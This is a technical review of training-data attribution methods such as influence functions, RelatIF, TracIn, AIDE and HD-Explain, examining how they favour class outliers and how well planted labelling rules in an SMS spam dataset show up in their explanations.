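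The correlation is an imperfect measure of repetition. If explanations have a similarity of 0.95 for every similar pair of messages and 0.90 for every dissimilar pair, the explainer returns almost the same list for every message. The correlation is still close to 1, because it measures how consistently explanation similarity rises with message similarity, not how much the lists have in common. Leaving out moderately similar messages also tends to increase the correlation, since only the extremes remain.

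The predicted class may account for part of the result too. Nematov and colleagues define continuity for inputs with the same outcome, but they don't mention restricting the pairs to such inputs. The messages least similar to a spam message will often be ordinary ones. If an explainer returns only supporters, it will tend to return spam for the spam message and ordinary messages for the ordinary one, so the explanations will differ even if every spam message gets the same list. AIDE has a further advantage because it uses embedding similarity to choose its examples, and the test uses the same kind of similarity to judge them.

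### Similarity and nearest neighbours

The relevance measure has a similar weakness. A nearest-neighbour search returns the $N$ training examples most similar to the target, so it always achieves the highest possible relevance if it uses the same similarity function as the measure.

Such a search doesn't take the model's training into account. For the dog and fish pictures, one could run it on the pretrained embeddings before adding the new layers. If someone then shuffled the labels and trained the classifier, it would learn something different, but the search would return the same photographs with the same relevance. The search could even return a photograph that made the prediction less likely. If the closest match to a goldfish is another goldfish mislabelled "dog", that photograph raises the relevance of the explanation, although training on it made the model less likely to answer "fish".

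Relevance is still useful for detecting explanations that have nothing to do with the target. But the scores are hard to interpret because Nematov and colleagues don't report what a nearest-neighbour search or random picks would score on the same data. Many networks produce embeddings without negative values, so even unrelated photographs can have a fairly high cosine similarity. If two random photographs had an average similarity of 0.5, the influence functions' score of 0.50 would be no better than chance. If the average were 0.3, their examples would be noticeably related to the targets. Without a nearest-neighbour score, it is also unclear whether RelatIF's 0.74 is close to the maximum or well below it.

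In the AIDE paper, Nematov and colleagues also note that their similarity measure worked well for text messages but didn't always reflect how close two images were. They don't say how often it failed, or whether this affected some explainers' relevance scores more than others'.

Barshan and colleagues checked how much RelatIF's explanations overlap with the results of a nearest-neighbour search. They compared the two methods' lists of 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the straight-line distance between images to find the neighbours.

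| Method | Shared with nearest neighbours, MNIST | Shared with nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| RelatIF | 26–35% | 2.6–5.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.3–2.7% | 0.67–1.24% |

On MNIST, a simple search by pixel distance would also have found about a third of RelatIF's examples. This is plausible for a logistic regression, because after dividing out the size of an example's effect, RelatIF is left with a comparison of pixels, weighted by the curvature of the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gradients depend on learned features, and the agreement with pixel distance nearly disappears. Influence functions agree with the search much less often than RelatIF, but still far more often than chance, which is at most 0.04% for these list lengths.

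For two CIFAR-10 images, Barshan and colleagues also compare RelatIF's examples with the nearest neighbours in pixel space. The neighbours have a similar composition of pixels but show different kinds of objects, while RelatIF's examples belong to the right class. Barshan and colleagues therefore argue that the neighbours provide no evidence of why the model classified the images correctly. For that network, then, a simple pixel search is not equivalent to RelatIF. A search on the network's own embeddings would be a stronger alternative, and it is the relevant comparison for the dog and fish results because relevance there is based on embeddings.

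High relevance and low repetition also don't guarantee that an explanation reflects what the model learned. RelatIF scored best on both in the dog and fish experiment, but did poorly when Nematov and colleagues tested whether its explanations revealed a labelling rule they had planted in text messages.

Barshan and colleagues used the results of their MNIST retraining experiment to measure how specific an example is to a target without relying on resemblance. They divided the change in the target's loss by the change in the parameters, so an image scores highly if removing it affects the target a lot relative to its effect on the whole model. The ratio was 0.31 for the top image by influence functions, 0.30 for the nearest neighbour, and 0.46 and 0.48 for the two versions of RelatIF. By this measure, the image that looked most like the target was no more specific to it than the image chosen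 by influence functions. The measure favours RelatIF, whose score estimates such a ratio. However, the standard errors are between 0.17 and 0.23, so the experiment's 100 targets are too few to establish a difference between any of the methods.

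## Methods that keep class outliers from dominating

RelatIF ranks training examples by how much they affect the target relative to how much they affect the whole model. Influence functions give every training example the same tiny change in weight and compare the resulting changes in the target's loss. Class outliers rank high because the same change in weight moves the model further. To derive RelatIF, Barshan and colleagues instead let the change in weight differ between examples but set a fixed limit on how much the model can change. The top example is the one that can change the target's loss most within that limit.

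### Two limits, two forms of RelatIF

Let $g_i$ and $g_t$ be the gradients on training example $i$ and on the target, and let the weight of example $i$ in training change by $\epsilon$. Under the approximation that influence functions use, the parameters shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$ and the target's loss changes by $-\epsilon I_{t,i}$, where $I_{t,i}=g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$ is the influence-function score. For each example, one then solves

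$$\max_{\epsilon}\;|\epsilon\,I_{t,i}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\epsilon\,H^{-1}g_i\|\le\delta.$$

The change in loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is largest when the parameters have moved the full distance $\delta$. That happens at $|\epsilon|=\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The limit $\delta$ is the same for every example and can't affect the ranking, which leaves the parameter-based score

$$\frac{I_{t,i}}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

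Distance between parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because predictions are far more sensitive to some weights than to others. The loss-based form therefore limits the expected squared change in the loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities.

Here Barshan and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average of $g(z)\,g(z)^{\top}$ over those inputs and labels. In logistic regression the two matrices are identical. When the weight of example $i$ changes by $\epsilon$, the loss on an example $z$ changes by $-\epsilon\,g(z)^{\top}F^{-1}g_i$, and the expected square of this is

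$$\epsilon^2\,g_i^{\top}F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(z)\,g(z)^{\top}\big]\,F^{-1}g_i=\epsilon^2\,g_i^{\top}F^{-1}g_i=\epsilon^2\,I_{i,i}.$$

The expectation in the middle equals $F$, so it cancels one of the two inverses. What remains is the example's influence on itself. The same argument as before then gives the score

$$\frac{I_{t,i}}{\sqrt{I_{i,i}}}.$$

An influence-function score depends on both the length and the direction of the parameter shift. A long shift can have a large component along the target's gradient even if the two point in rather different directions. Dividing by the length of the shift leaves the cosine of the angle between them, times the length of the target's gradient, which is the same for all training examples. The loss-based score is also a cosine, but it uses $F^{-1}$ to measure lengths and angles. In Barshan and colleagues' small example with a straight class boundary,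 RelatIF shrank the region in which the outlier ranked first. Outside that region, 65 other examples each ranked first somewhere, compared with five under influence functions.

### The residual cancels

In binary logistic regression, the gradient on a training example is its residual times its features, $g_i=r_i\,x_i$. The parameter-based score is then

$$\frac{r_t\,r_i\,(x_t^{\top}H^{-1}x_i)}{|r_i|\,\|H^{-1}x_i\|}=\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\;r_t\;\frac{x_t^{\top}H^{-1}x_i}{\|H^{-1}x_i\|}.$$

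The size of the training residual cancels, but its sign, which depends only on the label, still separates supporters from opposers. The size also cancels in the loss-based form, because $\sqrt{I_{i,i}}$ is proportional to $|r_i|$. The same happens in a deep network that outputs a single raw score.

Suppose again that the typical goldfish has a similarity of 0.9 to the target and the class outlier 0.3, and that the loss curves equally in all directions. Leaving the residuals out of the score raises the typical goldfish from 0.018 to 0.9 and the outlier from 0.24 to 0.3, so the typical goldfish now scores higher. For the dog target, the outlier is still an opposer, at −0.5, but the typical dog now has the larger absolute score, 0.9.

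In this model, RelatIF ignores the loss, although Nematov and colleagues write in the AIDE paper that it works by "penalizing samples that have high loss". Two photographs with the same label and features would get the same score even if the model fitted one far worse. The outlier loses an advantage it had under influence functions, but it can still rank first for a target it closely resembles.

However, RelatIF can penalise unusual features. The earlier case with uneven curvature shows this, and also shows how RelatIF differs from simpler ways of dividing out the residual. In that case, the rare feature counts 50 times as much as the common one. The target has features (0.995, 0.1), the typical example has (1, 0) and the outlier has (0.6, 0.8). The table leaves out the target's residual.

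| Score | Typical example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Influence functions, training gradient scaled to length one | 0.995 | 4.6 |
| RelatIF (parameters) | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| RelatIF (loss) | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.995 | 0.68 |

The inverse Hessian stretches the outlier's parameter shift along the rare feature to a length of 40. Parameter-based RelatIF divides by that length, so the outlier scores well below its plain similarity of 0.68. A well-fitted photograph with the same features and label would score just as low. If the target were also at (0.6, 0.8), the outlier would score 0.81 and the typical example 0.6, so RelatIF would return the outlier.

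### What RelatIF gives up

A RelatIF score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. With equal curvature, the typical goldfish's training weight has to change 40 times as much as the outlier's to move the parameters the same distance, because its residual is 40 times smaller. RelatIF in effect compares one copy of the outlier with 40 copies of the goldfish, although the training set contains one of each.

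The averaging model trained on 2, 3 and 10 shows how much information RelatIF can remove. The model has a single parameter, so each example shifts it either up or down, and RelatIF divides out the size of the shift. For the target with a true value of 3, influence functions give the examples 2, 3 and 10 scores of 12, 8 and −20, while RelatIF gives them +4, +4 and −4. In a larger model, the shifts differ in direction and the ranking is informative again, but the scores still leave out the size of each shift. This is consistent with the MNIST retraining experiment, where RelatIF's top images had a slightly smaller average effect on the targets.

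The denominator also takes a lot of computation. Influence functions need one product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient per target, and then only a dot product for each training example. RelatIF also needs an inverse-Hessian product for every training example, or 1,800 for the dog and fish pictures. The denominators don't depend on the target, so one can compute them once and store them. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues compute them with approximations of the Hessian that ignore interactions between blocks of parameters. The accuracy of the ranking then depends on the approximations in both the numerator and the denominator.

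### Scaling every gradient to length one

A remedy that takes less computation is to divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with others. This turns the gradient product into the gradient cosine, which did best in Hanawa and colleagues' class and subclass tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the same step to several influence methods and call it renormalisation. For influence functions, only the training gradient needs scaling, because the target's gradient is the same for all training examples. For representer points, renormalisation replaces the residual with its sign.

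For TracIn, both gradients need scaling at every checkpoint:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_i,t)}{\|\nabla\ell(\theta_i,z)\|\;\|\nabla\ell(\theta_i,t)\|}.$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this score GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity. The target's gradient tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still close to their random starting values, so without scaling a single early checkpoint can dominate the sum. In the earlier example with five checkpoints, leaving out the first one put the outlier ahead. With unit-length gradients and equal step sizes, each checkpoint adds 0.9 for the goldfish and 0.3 for the outlier, so the goldfish scores three times as high whichever checkpoints are available. In a real network the features also change during training, so the choice of checkpoints still affects the scores to some extent.

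Renormalised influence functions are less reliable against outliers, because they shorten the gradient before multiplying it by the inverse Hessian. In the case with uneven curvature, they reduced the outlier's lead from a factor of 185 to 4.6 but still ranked it first. This may be one reason GAS found the planted handwritten zeros much better than the other renormalised scores, although GAS also has the advantage of using earlier stages of training.

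Even after each gradient is divided by its total length, a few layers can dominate the comparison. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks on CIFAR-10 with planted examples that taught them to classify marked aeroplanes as birds. The first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the length of the target's gradient. Suppose two gradients each have a length of 3 in one layer and 0.1 in another, with a cosine of 0.2 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second. The overall cosine is about 0.2, nearly the same as for the first layer alone. Scaling each layer separately and averaging the two cosines gives 0.55. In the experiment that removed groups of ordinary photographs, this layer-by-layer version did best, except when the researchers removed a large share of the data.

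Renormalisation adds almost no computation to the original method, because the explainer has already computed the gradients and finding their lengths takes little extra work. GAS does need a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, as does the checkpoint form of TracIn. Hammoudeh and Lowd prefer their approach to RelatIF partly because of this low overhead and partly because RelatIF works only with influence functions.

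The information lost by using gradient cosine depends on the model. In binary logistic regression on frozen features, the gradient cosine of two examples with the same label equals the cosine similarity of their features. If the features are never negative, the supporters are therefore the target's nearest neighbours among the training photographs with its label. Two classifiers with very different weights on the same embeddings would give the same explanation for any target they assign to the same class. High relevance and low repetition are then easy to achieve, but the explanation contains no information about what the last layer learned. The inverse Hessian in RelatIF at least depends on the model's predictions.

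With three or more classes, the cosine keeps some information about the predictions because the direction of the residual remains. For a linear last layer,

$$\cos(g_z,g_t)=\cos(r_z,r_t)\,\cos(x_z,x_t).$$

The model gives the target bird 0.9 for bird and 0.1 for dog. A training bird at 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 on dog, has a residual cosine of 1 with the target. If the 0.02 is on fish instead, the cosine is only 0.5, so a well-fitted bird loses half its score because of where the model puts the last two percentage points. The outlier labelled "fish" from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.40 and still counts as a supporter of the target. For examples with even smaller residuals, the way the model divides the remaining probability may be little more than noise, but scaling the gradient to length one gives it full weight.

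### AIDE

Nematov and colleagues' method, AIDE, keeps influence functions and adds other criteria. It computes the influence of every training example on the target, then sorts the examples into four groups.

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

If the prediction is "fish", the support group contains fish that make this answer more likely. The support-by-contrast group contains dogs that do the same, presumably by helping the model learn the boundary between the two classes. If influence were measured with a plain gradient product, both contrast groups would be empty for binary logistic regression with no negative features, because every fish would support the prediction and every dog would oppose it. AIDE can find examples for these groups because the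 inverse Hessian sometimes reverses the sign of an example's influence, so the examples it finds may be sensitive to damping.

Next, AIDE keeps only the most extreme scores. A positive score must lie at least three interquartile ranges above the third quartile, and a negative score at least three below the first. The interquartile range is the distance between these two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the scores. If the quartiles are −0.01 and 0.01, the range is 0.02 and the cut-offs are −0.07 and 0.07. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one in a million would pass on each side, so the filter depends on the distribution having a few very large scores.

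High-residual examples produce such scores. With these cut-offs, the class outlier in the goldfish example passes with 0.24, while the typical goldfish fails with 0.018, so AIDE can't return the typical goldfish however closely it resembles the target. AIDE avoids unrelated outliers by selecting similar examples from those with high influence, which works only if some high-influence examples are similar to the target.

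From each group, AIDE then picks a small set $\mathcal{E}$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{z\in\mathcal{E}}\big(0.2\,|I(z,t)|+0.8\,P(z,t)\big)+0.5\,D(\mathcal{E}).$$

Proximity $P$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the example and the target. Diversity $D$ is one minus the average similarity between the examples in the set. Trying every possible set would take too long, so AIDE adds one example at a time, always the one that increases the sum most. A separate threshold keeps it from choosing near-identical examples.

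Proximity lies between 0 and 1 when the embeddings have no negative values, but influence has no upper limit. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 therefore don't show which criterion matters more. Suppose an outlier and a more relevant photograph have both passed the filter, with the scores below for two targets. The model classifies one target with high confidence (a residual of 0.02) and the other with low confidence (a residual of 0.5). Influence is proportional to the target's residual, so it is 25 times as high for the low-confidence target.

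| Candidate | Proximity | Influence, confident target | Weighted sum | Influence, undecided target | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 24 | 5.04 |
| Relevant photograph | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 8 | 2.32 |

AIDE would choose the relevant photograph for the target the classifier is confident about and the outlier for the target it is undecided about, even though neither one's proximity to the target has changed. The size of the target's residual has no effect on the ranking when examples are ranked by influence alone, but in AIDE it shifts the balance between the criteria.

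A constant factor can do the same. Nematov and colleagues leave the factor $1/n$ out of the influence score because it is the same for every example. Omitting it doesn't change a ranking by influence, but it does change this sum. With $n = 1{,}800$ photographs, including the factor would make the relevant photograph win for both targets. The published formula doesn't rescale the influence score, so anyone applying AIDE to a new model should check the range of the scores before adopting the weights.

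The AIDE paper also describes its weights inconsistently. Nematov and colleagues say they gave proximity more weight for text messages and influence more weight for images, but then say they used 0.2 for influence and 0.8 for proximity in all experiments. These statements conflict for the dog and fish pictures, unless the scale of the influence scores gave influence more weight in practice.

They report that the diversity weight made little difference as long as it wasn't zero. One likely reason is that diversity enters the sum only once and can contribute at most 0.5, while the proximity of four examples can contribute up to 3.2.

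The groups AIDE shows depend on the purpose of the explanation. For a prediction that seems correct, it shows the two supporting groups, and for a wrong one it shows all four. For an ambiguous target, it shows the support and oppose groups so the user can compare the evidence for the two answers. In a binary classifier that chooses between "fish" and "dog", an example that opposes "fish" for a given target supports "dog", and the two effects are equal in size when the model is evenly split.

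The extra criteria add little computing time, since calculating the influence scores takes most of it. But AIDE replaces a single ranking with up to four lists and adds several settings to tune. The user also has to decide whether a prediction looks right, wrong or ambiguous before seeing the examples that might help them decide.

### HD-Explain

Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2025), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, propose HD-Explain, a method that doesn't use parameter gradients. It is based on the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of data departs from the distribution that a model has learned. The discrepancy is an average over all pairs of data points, and HD-Explain uses the value for a single pair, the target and one training example, as the score.

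For each point, the method computes a vector $s$ with two parts. One is the gradient of the log-probability of the point's label with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image. The other is the list of log-probabilities for all classes. The target has no known label, so HD-Explain uses the predicted one. The score for points $a$ and $b$ is

$$\operatorname{trace}(\nabla_a\nabla_b k)+k\,(s_a\cdot s_b)+\nabla_a k\cdot s_b+\nabla_b k\cdot s_a,$$

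where $k(a,b)$ is a similarity function. By default it is $\exp(-\gamma\|a-b\|^2)$, which falls towards zero as the points move apart. Sarvmaili and colleagues interpret the first term as the similarity of the raw data and the second as similarity from the model's point of view. They conjecture that the last two reflect how a prediction would change if a training example lay closer to the target.

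With two classes, the residual still affects $s$ because the input gradient is proportional to it, so the first part of $s$ is larger for a badly fitted example. The log-probability part is instead longer when the model is confident. The log-probabilities are −0.01 and −4.6 when one class has probability 0.99, and −1.6 and −0.2 when it has probability 0.2. The similarity function is the main protection against outliers. By default, it multiplies every term, so a training image far from the target scores close to zero however badly the model fits it.

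Sarvmaili and colleagues tested HD-Explain on CIFAR-10, house numbers photographed from the street, brain scans and microscope images of ovarian cancer. The classifier was ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. They compared HD-Explain with influence functions, representer points and TracIn at the final checkpoint, all three computed from the last layer only. They measured repetition by coverage, which is the active domain divided by the product of the number of targets and the list length. The existing methods had a coverage of 10% to 50%. Sarvmaili and colleagues describe HD-Explain's coverage as substantially higher but show the values only in a chart.

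These percentages are hard to compare with other results because coverage tends to fall as the number of targets grows. Sarvmaili and colleagues used 30 altered copies of each training image as targets, each made by either adding slight noise or flipping the image. Even if every training image appeared in some explanation, coverage over all the copies together couldn't exceed 1 in 30, or 3.3%, so the published figures must come from smaller sets of targets.

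They also counted how often an explanation included the original of the noisy copy. HD-Explain found it more than 80% of the time, and the other methods at most 10%. Such low rates are expected if high-residual images outrank the original. But a simple search for the closest pixels would also find the original of a slightly noisy copy, so the test provides little evidence about influence. HD-Explain did worse on flipped images, which no longer match the original pixel by pixel. Flipping had less effect on a version that compares last-layer embeddings instead of pixels, and on a version whose similarity function falls more slowly with distance.

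Sarvmaili and colleagues didn't test RelatIF because they said such variants offer no fundamental improvement over the original methods. That claim is hard to reconcile with Barshan and colleagues' counts, in which RelatIF used more than three times as many different images as influence functions. It remains unclear whether HD-Explain repeats examples less often than the best existing remedy.

The method is practical for large networks because, for each training example, it stores only one number per pixel value and one per class. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,082 numbers, compared with 11 million for a full gradient. However, a high score doesn't estimate how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the example. The theory also doesn't directly explain why a high score for one pair should make a good explanation, since it concerns the average over all pairs, which training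 is supposed to make small.

### DualView and DualXDA

Support vector machines also limit the effect of the residual. These linear classifiers leave as wide a margin as possible between the classes, and only examples inside the margin, on its edge or on the wrong side affect the trained classifier. Barshan and colleagues show that for these classifiers, influence functions rank such examples by their similarity to the target, with no extra weight for a high loss. RelatIF does the same after scaling the examples' feature vectors to length one.

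*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the method now called DualXDA, explains a neural network by replacing its last layer with a support vector machine trained on the network's embeddings. The influence of a training example is its coefficient in the new classifier times the dot product of its embedding and the target's. The setting that controls how heavily training penalizes errors also caps the coefficients, so a single badly misclassified example can't gain unlimited weight.

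Most training examples get a coefficient of zero, which keeps explanations short. However, the coefficients don't depend on the target, so every explanation draws on the same examples. If only 200 of 1,800 photographs have non-zero coefficients, the active domain can't exceed 200. Those 200 are near or beyond the boundary, where class outliers tend to be, so a typical goldfish far from the boundary would never appear in an explanation.

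Whether this leads to more repetition in practice is an open question. Yolcu and colleagues evaluated DualView with Hanawa and colleagues' two tests, as well as a search for wrong labels and a test for misleading marks planted in the training images. None of these measures how much explanations of different targets overlap. They found that DualView performed comparably to the alternatives with far less computation. However, it explains the substitute classifier, which may disagree with the original network on some targets.

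### Normalised gradients in language models

Researchers use the same correction for language models, though not always because of high losses. LESS, a method that selects training data for fine-tuning, sums gradient similarities over checkpoints much as TracIn does. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS uses cosine similarity so that an answer's length doesn't affect the selection through the size of its gradient. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) writes gradient-based attribution as a product of gradients that have been compressed, corrected for curvature and then scaled to length one. Scaling after the curvature correction, as in RelatIF, also removes the extra length that the inverse Hessian gives to unusual examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution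 Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients, unit-length gradients and optimiser-adjusted gradients as separate representations, since normalisation can change which training texts a method returns.

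## Whether explanations reveal a rule the model has learned

If researchers plant a labelling rule in the training data, they know one thing the model should have learned and can check whether its explanations reveal it. In the AIDE paper, Nematov and colleagues ran this test on their spam classifier, following a protocol they credit to Nauta and colleagues. They chose a condition, such as "the message is in French", and gave one label to most of the training messages that met it and the other label to the rest. After training, they checked that the classifier applied the rule to new messages. They then explained its predictions for target messages that met the condition and counted how many of the training messages in the explanations also met it.

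A training message that meets the condition is a rule follower if it has the label the rule prescribes, and a rule breaker if it has the other one. For a condition $c$, Nematov and colleagues define correctness as

$$\text{Cor}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t:\,c(t)}\left[\frac{\big|\{x\in E(t):c(x)\}\big|}{|E(t)|}\right],$$

where $E(t)$ is the explanation of the target $t$ and the average runs over targets that meet the condition. If three of the five messages in an explanation of a French target are French, its correctness is 0.6.

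The AIDE paper splits this measure into a follower score and a breaker score. For a French message classified as spam, French spam in the training data (followers) should support the prediction, and French non-spam, or ham (breakers), should oppose it. The follower score is the share of followers among the supporters an explainer returns, and the breaker score is the share of breakers among the opposers.

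### Three rules for text messages

The SMS collection has 5,574 messages. The table shows how many met each condition before and after the change, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

| Rule | Before | Followers | Breakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | None | 88 spam | 22 ham | 4.0 to 1 |
| Messages under 30 characters with a question mark are spam | 197, all ham | 157 spam | 43 ham | 3.7 to 1 |
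| Messages with four consecutive digits are ham | 512, of which 504 spam | 398 ham | 114 spam | 3.5 to 1 |

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The second rule starts with 197 messages and ends with 200. The slides by Nematov and colleagues give a proportion of 3 to 1 for all three rules, which would mean about 82 French spam messages and 28 French ham. The slides also illustrate the third rule with a message that contains a phone number and is marked "SPAM", although the rule makes such messages ham. This example may be a rule breaker or a mistake. These differences are too small to affect the comparison between explainers much.

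For the second and third rules, the messages that follow the rule are the ones whose labels were changed, and nearly all of those that break it kept their original labels. A message that breaks the third rule is usually ordinary spam with a phone number in it, and is an outlier only because the researchers relabelled most of the messages like it.

### Whether the classifier learned the rules

An explainer can't reveal a rule that the classifier ignores, so Nematov and colleagues first compared classifiers trained with and without each rule.

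| Rule | Accuracy on test messages that meet the condition | Log-likelihood, planted messages | Log-likelihood, other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | −5.87 → −0.42 | −9.4 → −9.2 |
| Short question | 0.85 | −12 → −3.4 | −9.3 → −7.2 |
| Four digits | 0.92 | −0.07 → −1.83 | −10.6 → −9.5 |

They don't say which label the log-likelihood refers to. If it were each message's own label, a value of −9.4 would mean that the classifier gave the correct label of untouched messages a probability below 0.0001. The numbers make more sense as the average log probability of "spam". The typical probability of spam would then rise from 0.003 to 0.66 for the French messages and fall from 0.93 to 0.16 for messages with four digits, as the rules require.

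It rises only to 0.03 for the short questions, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.85. A few extremely low probabilities can pull down an average of logarithms, and the 43 breakers would have such probabilities if the classifier had memorised them. Even so, the evidence that the classifier learned the rule is weakest for these questions.

Nematov and colleagues conclude that the rules didn't affect the classifier's decisions on other messages. But they also report that probability scores changed for 15%, 24.5% and 12% of the untouched messages, if their unlabelled figures are percentages. The short-question rule changed the scores of the largest share.

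The classifier's accuracy was 0.83, so it still labelled about one in six French test messages as ham. French spam would normally oppose that prediction, so an explainer that was also scored on these misclassified messages could hardly reach a follower score above 0.83. AIDE reached 0.99, so Nematov and colleagues must have either left those messages out or measured influence against the label the rule prescribes.

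### Followers and breakers in the explanations

The AIDE paper gives these scores.

| Explainer | French: followers | French: breakers | Short question: followers | Short question: breakers | Four digits: followers | Four digits: breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| IF | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Datamodels | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
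| TracIn | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

RelatIF gave the most relevant and least repetitive explanations of the dog and fish pictures, but it does badly here. Only one in ten of the opposers it returned for short questions was a short question. Influence functions, whose image explanations were much more repetitive, are good at finding followers and breakers, except followers of the short-question rule.

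AIDE takes its candidates from influence functions, so the difference between their rows shows what AIDE's extra criteria add. On five of the six measures, AIDE scores between 0.01 lower and 0.06 higher. Most of its lead comes from the followers of the short-question rule, where it scores 0.88 and influence functions score 0.52.

The paper on class outliers reports correctness for lists of two, five and ten examples, counting followers and breakers together. The scores, in that order, are 0.76, 0.80 and 0.82 for influence functions, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79 for datamodels, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for RelatIF. The table's caption reads "image classification", but Nematov and colleagues state in the body of the paper that they applied the three rules to the text messages, and they describe no rule for images.

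The numbers are also evidence that the experiment used the text messages. Averaging the six scores in the AIDE paper gives 0.80 for influence functions, 0.75 for datamodels and 0.27 for RelatIF, which match the published values for lists of five. The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment, so the second set of numbers isn't independent confirmation of the first. The trade-off between relevance and correctness therefore compares relevance measured on images with correctness measured on text. Nobody has published both for the same classifier.

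For influence functions, the scores imply that 76% of the top two examples met the condition, compared with about 83% of the third to fifth and 84% of the sixth to tenth. Datamodels show a similar rise. This may be because a few ordinary class outliers, unrelated to the rule, took some of the top places.

### Comparison with random picks

The French messages make up 1.9% of the enlarged collection, the short questions 3.6% and the messages with four digits 9.2%. Every score in the table is at least as high as the percentage for its rule, so even RelatIF seems to do better than chance.

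These rates are too simple a baseline, because supporters mostly have the predicted label and opposers mostly have the other label. An explainer that picked random spam as supporters of a spam prediction would pick followers as often as they occur among spam. The following rates assume that 750 of the original 5,574 messages are spam, that each rule has its own classifier, and that the training set has the same proportions as the whole collection.

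| Rule | Followers among messages with their label | Breakers among messages with their label |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Short question | 17% | 0.9% |
| Four digits | 7.6% | 32% |

Compared with this baseline, RelatIF's results differ greatly between rules. For French breakers, it scores 0.25, which is about 55 times the rate for random ham, though far below the 0.91 of influence functions. For short-question followers, it scores 0.22, barely above the 0.17 expected by chance. For digit-rule breakers, it scores 0.15, less than half of what random spam would give, so it seems to select against these messages.

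TracIn scores 0.31 for the same breakers, which is what random picks would achieve. Nematov and colleagues attribute TracIn's results to a general weakness at finding examples that matter, and cite another paper that found the same weakness. They don't report which checkpoints they used, although the choice can change TracIn's ranking considerably.

### Whether RelatIF fails because of high loss

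Nematov and colleagues attribute RelatIF's scores to what they call its loss-based outlier elimination. The rule followers, and especially the rule breakers, have high losses because the data contain conflicting labels. RelatIF treats high-loss examples as outliers and leaves them out, including the messages that carry the rule. In the paper on class outliers, they add that RelatIF favors examples with very low loss.

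Part of this fits the results. RelatIF found fewer breakers than followers for all three rules, while influence functions did about as well on breakers as on followers, or better, for two of the three. A breaker contradicts most of the messages like it, so its loss should be higher than a follower's.

However, RelatIF's formula doesn't penalise loss in a two-class classifier, because the size of the training example's residual cancels out. It cancels exactly whether the network has one raw score or two, and damping doesn't change this. High losses may be correlated with whatever lowers the RelatIF scores, but they can't lower those scores directly.

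Unusual features are a more likely cause. French is rare in a collection of English messages, and parameter-based RelatIF can penalise rare features. Suppose again that a rare feature counts 50 times as much as a common one. The target is a French message with features (0.8, 0.6), where the second number is the value of the rare feature. One training message is French spam with features (0.6, 0.8), and another is typical English spam with features (1, 0).

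| Score, without either residual | French spam | English spam |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of features | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| RelatIF (parameters) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| RelatIF (loss) | 4.30 | 0.80 |

The parameter-based form ranks the English message first, even though the French one is more similar to the target and this form doesn't use the loss. The loss-based form puts the French message far ahead. Nematov and colleagues don't say which form they used. If they used the parameter-based one, the low scores may apply only to that form.

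The subclass test by Hanawa and colleagues, which also checks whether an explainer finds examples from a group that the labels don't reveal, provides some independent evidence for this. In that test, the order of RelatIF and influence functions is reversed. Their formula for RelatIF produces the same ranking as the loss-based form.

The two tests also differ in the losses of the hidden group. The planted messages have conflicting labels, but the cats merged with frogs into one class do not, so there is no reason to expect the cats to have especially high losses. Influence functions favour high-loss examples, which would make them better at finding the planted messages and worse at finding the cats. The reversal would therefore also be expected if influence functions did well on the spam data partly because the planted messages had high losses.

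### The missing control

A high correctness score shows that planted messages appear in explanations of targets that meet the condition, but not that they appear because the target meets it. An explainer that returned the same five French spam messages for every spam prediction would have a perfect follower score, yet its explanations would not reveal why any particular message was classified as spam.

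The published log-likelihoods suggest this could happen. If the typical French message gets a probability of 0.66 for "spam", French spam has a residual of about 0.34. A typical English spam message might have a residual of 0.02. If similarity is 0.9 between messages in the same language and 0.3 across languages, a plain gradient product without the target's residual gives the following scores.

| Target | French spam | Typical English spam |
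|---|---|---|
| French message | 0.306 | 0.006 |
| English spam message | 0.102 | 0.018 |

The French message ranks first for both targets. An explanation of the English prediction would include French messages, although the rule about French is irrelevant to that prediction.

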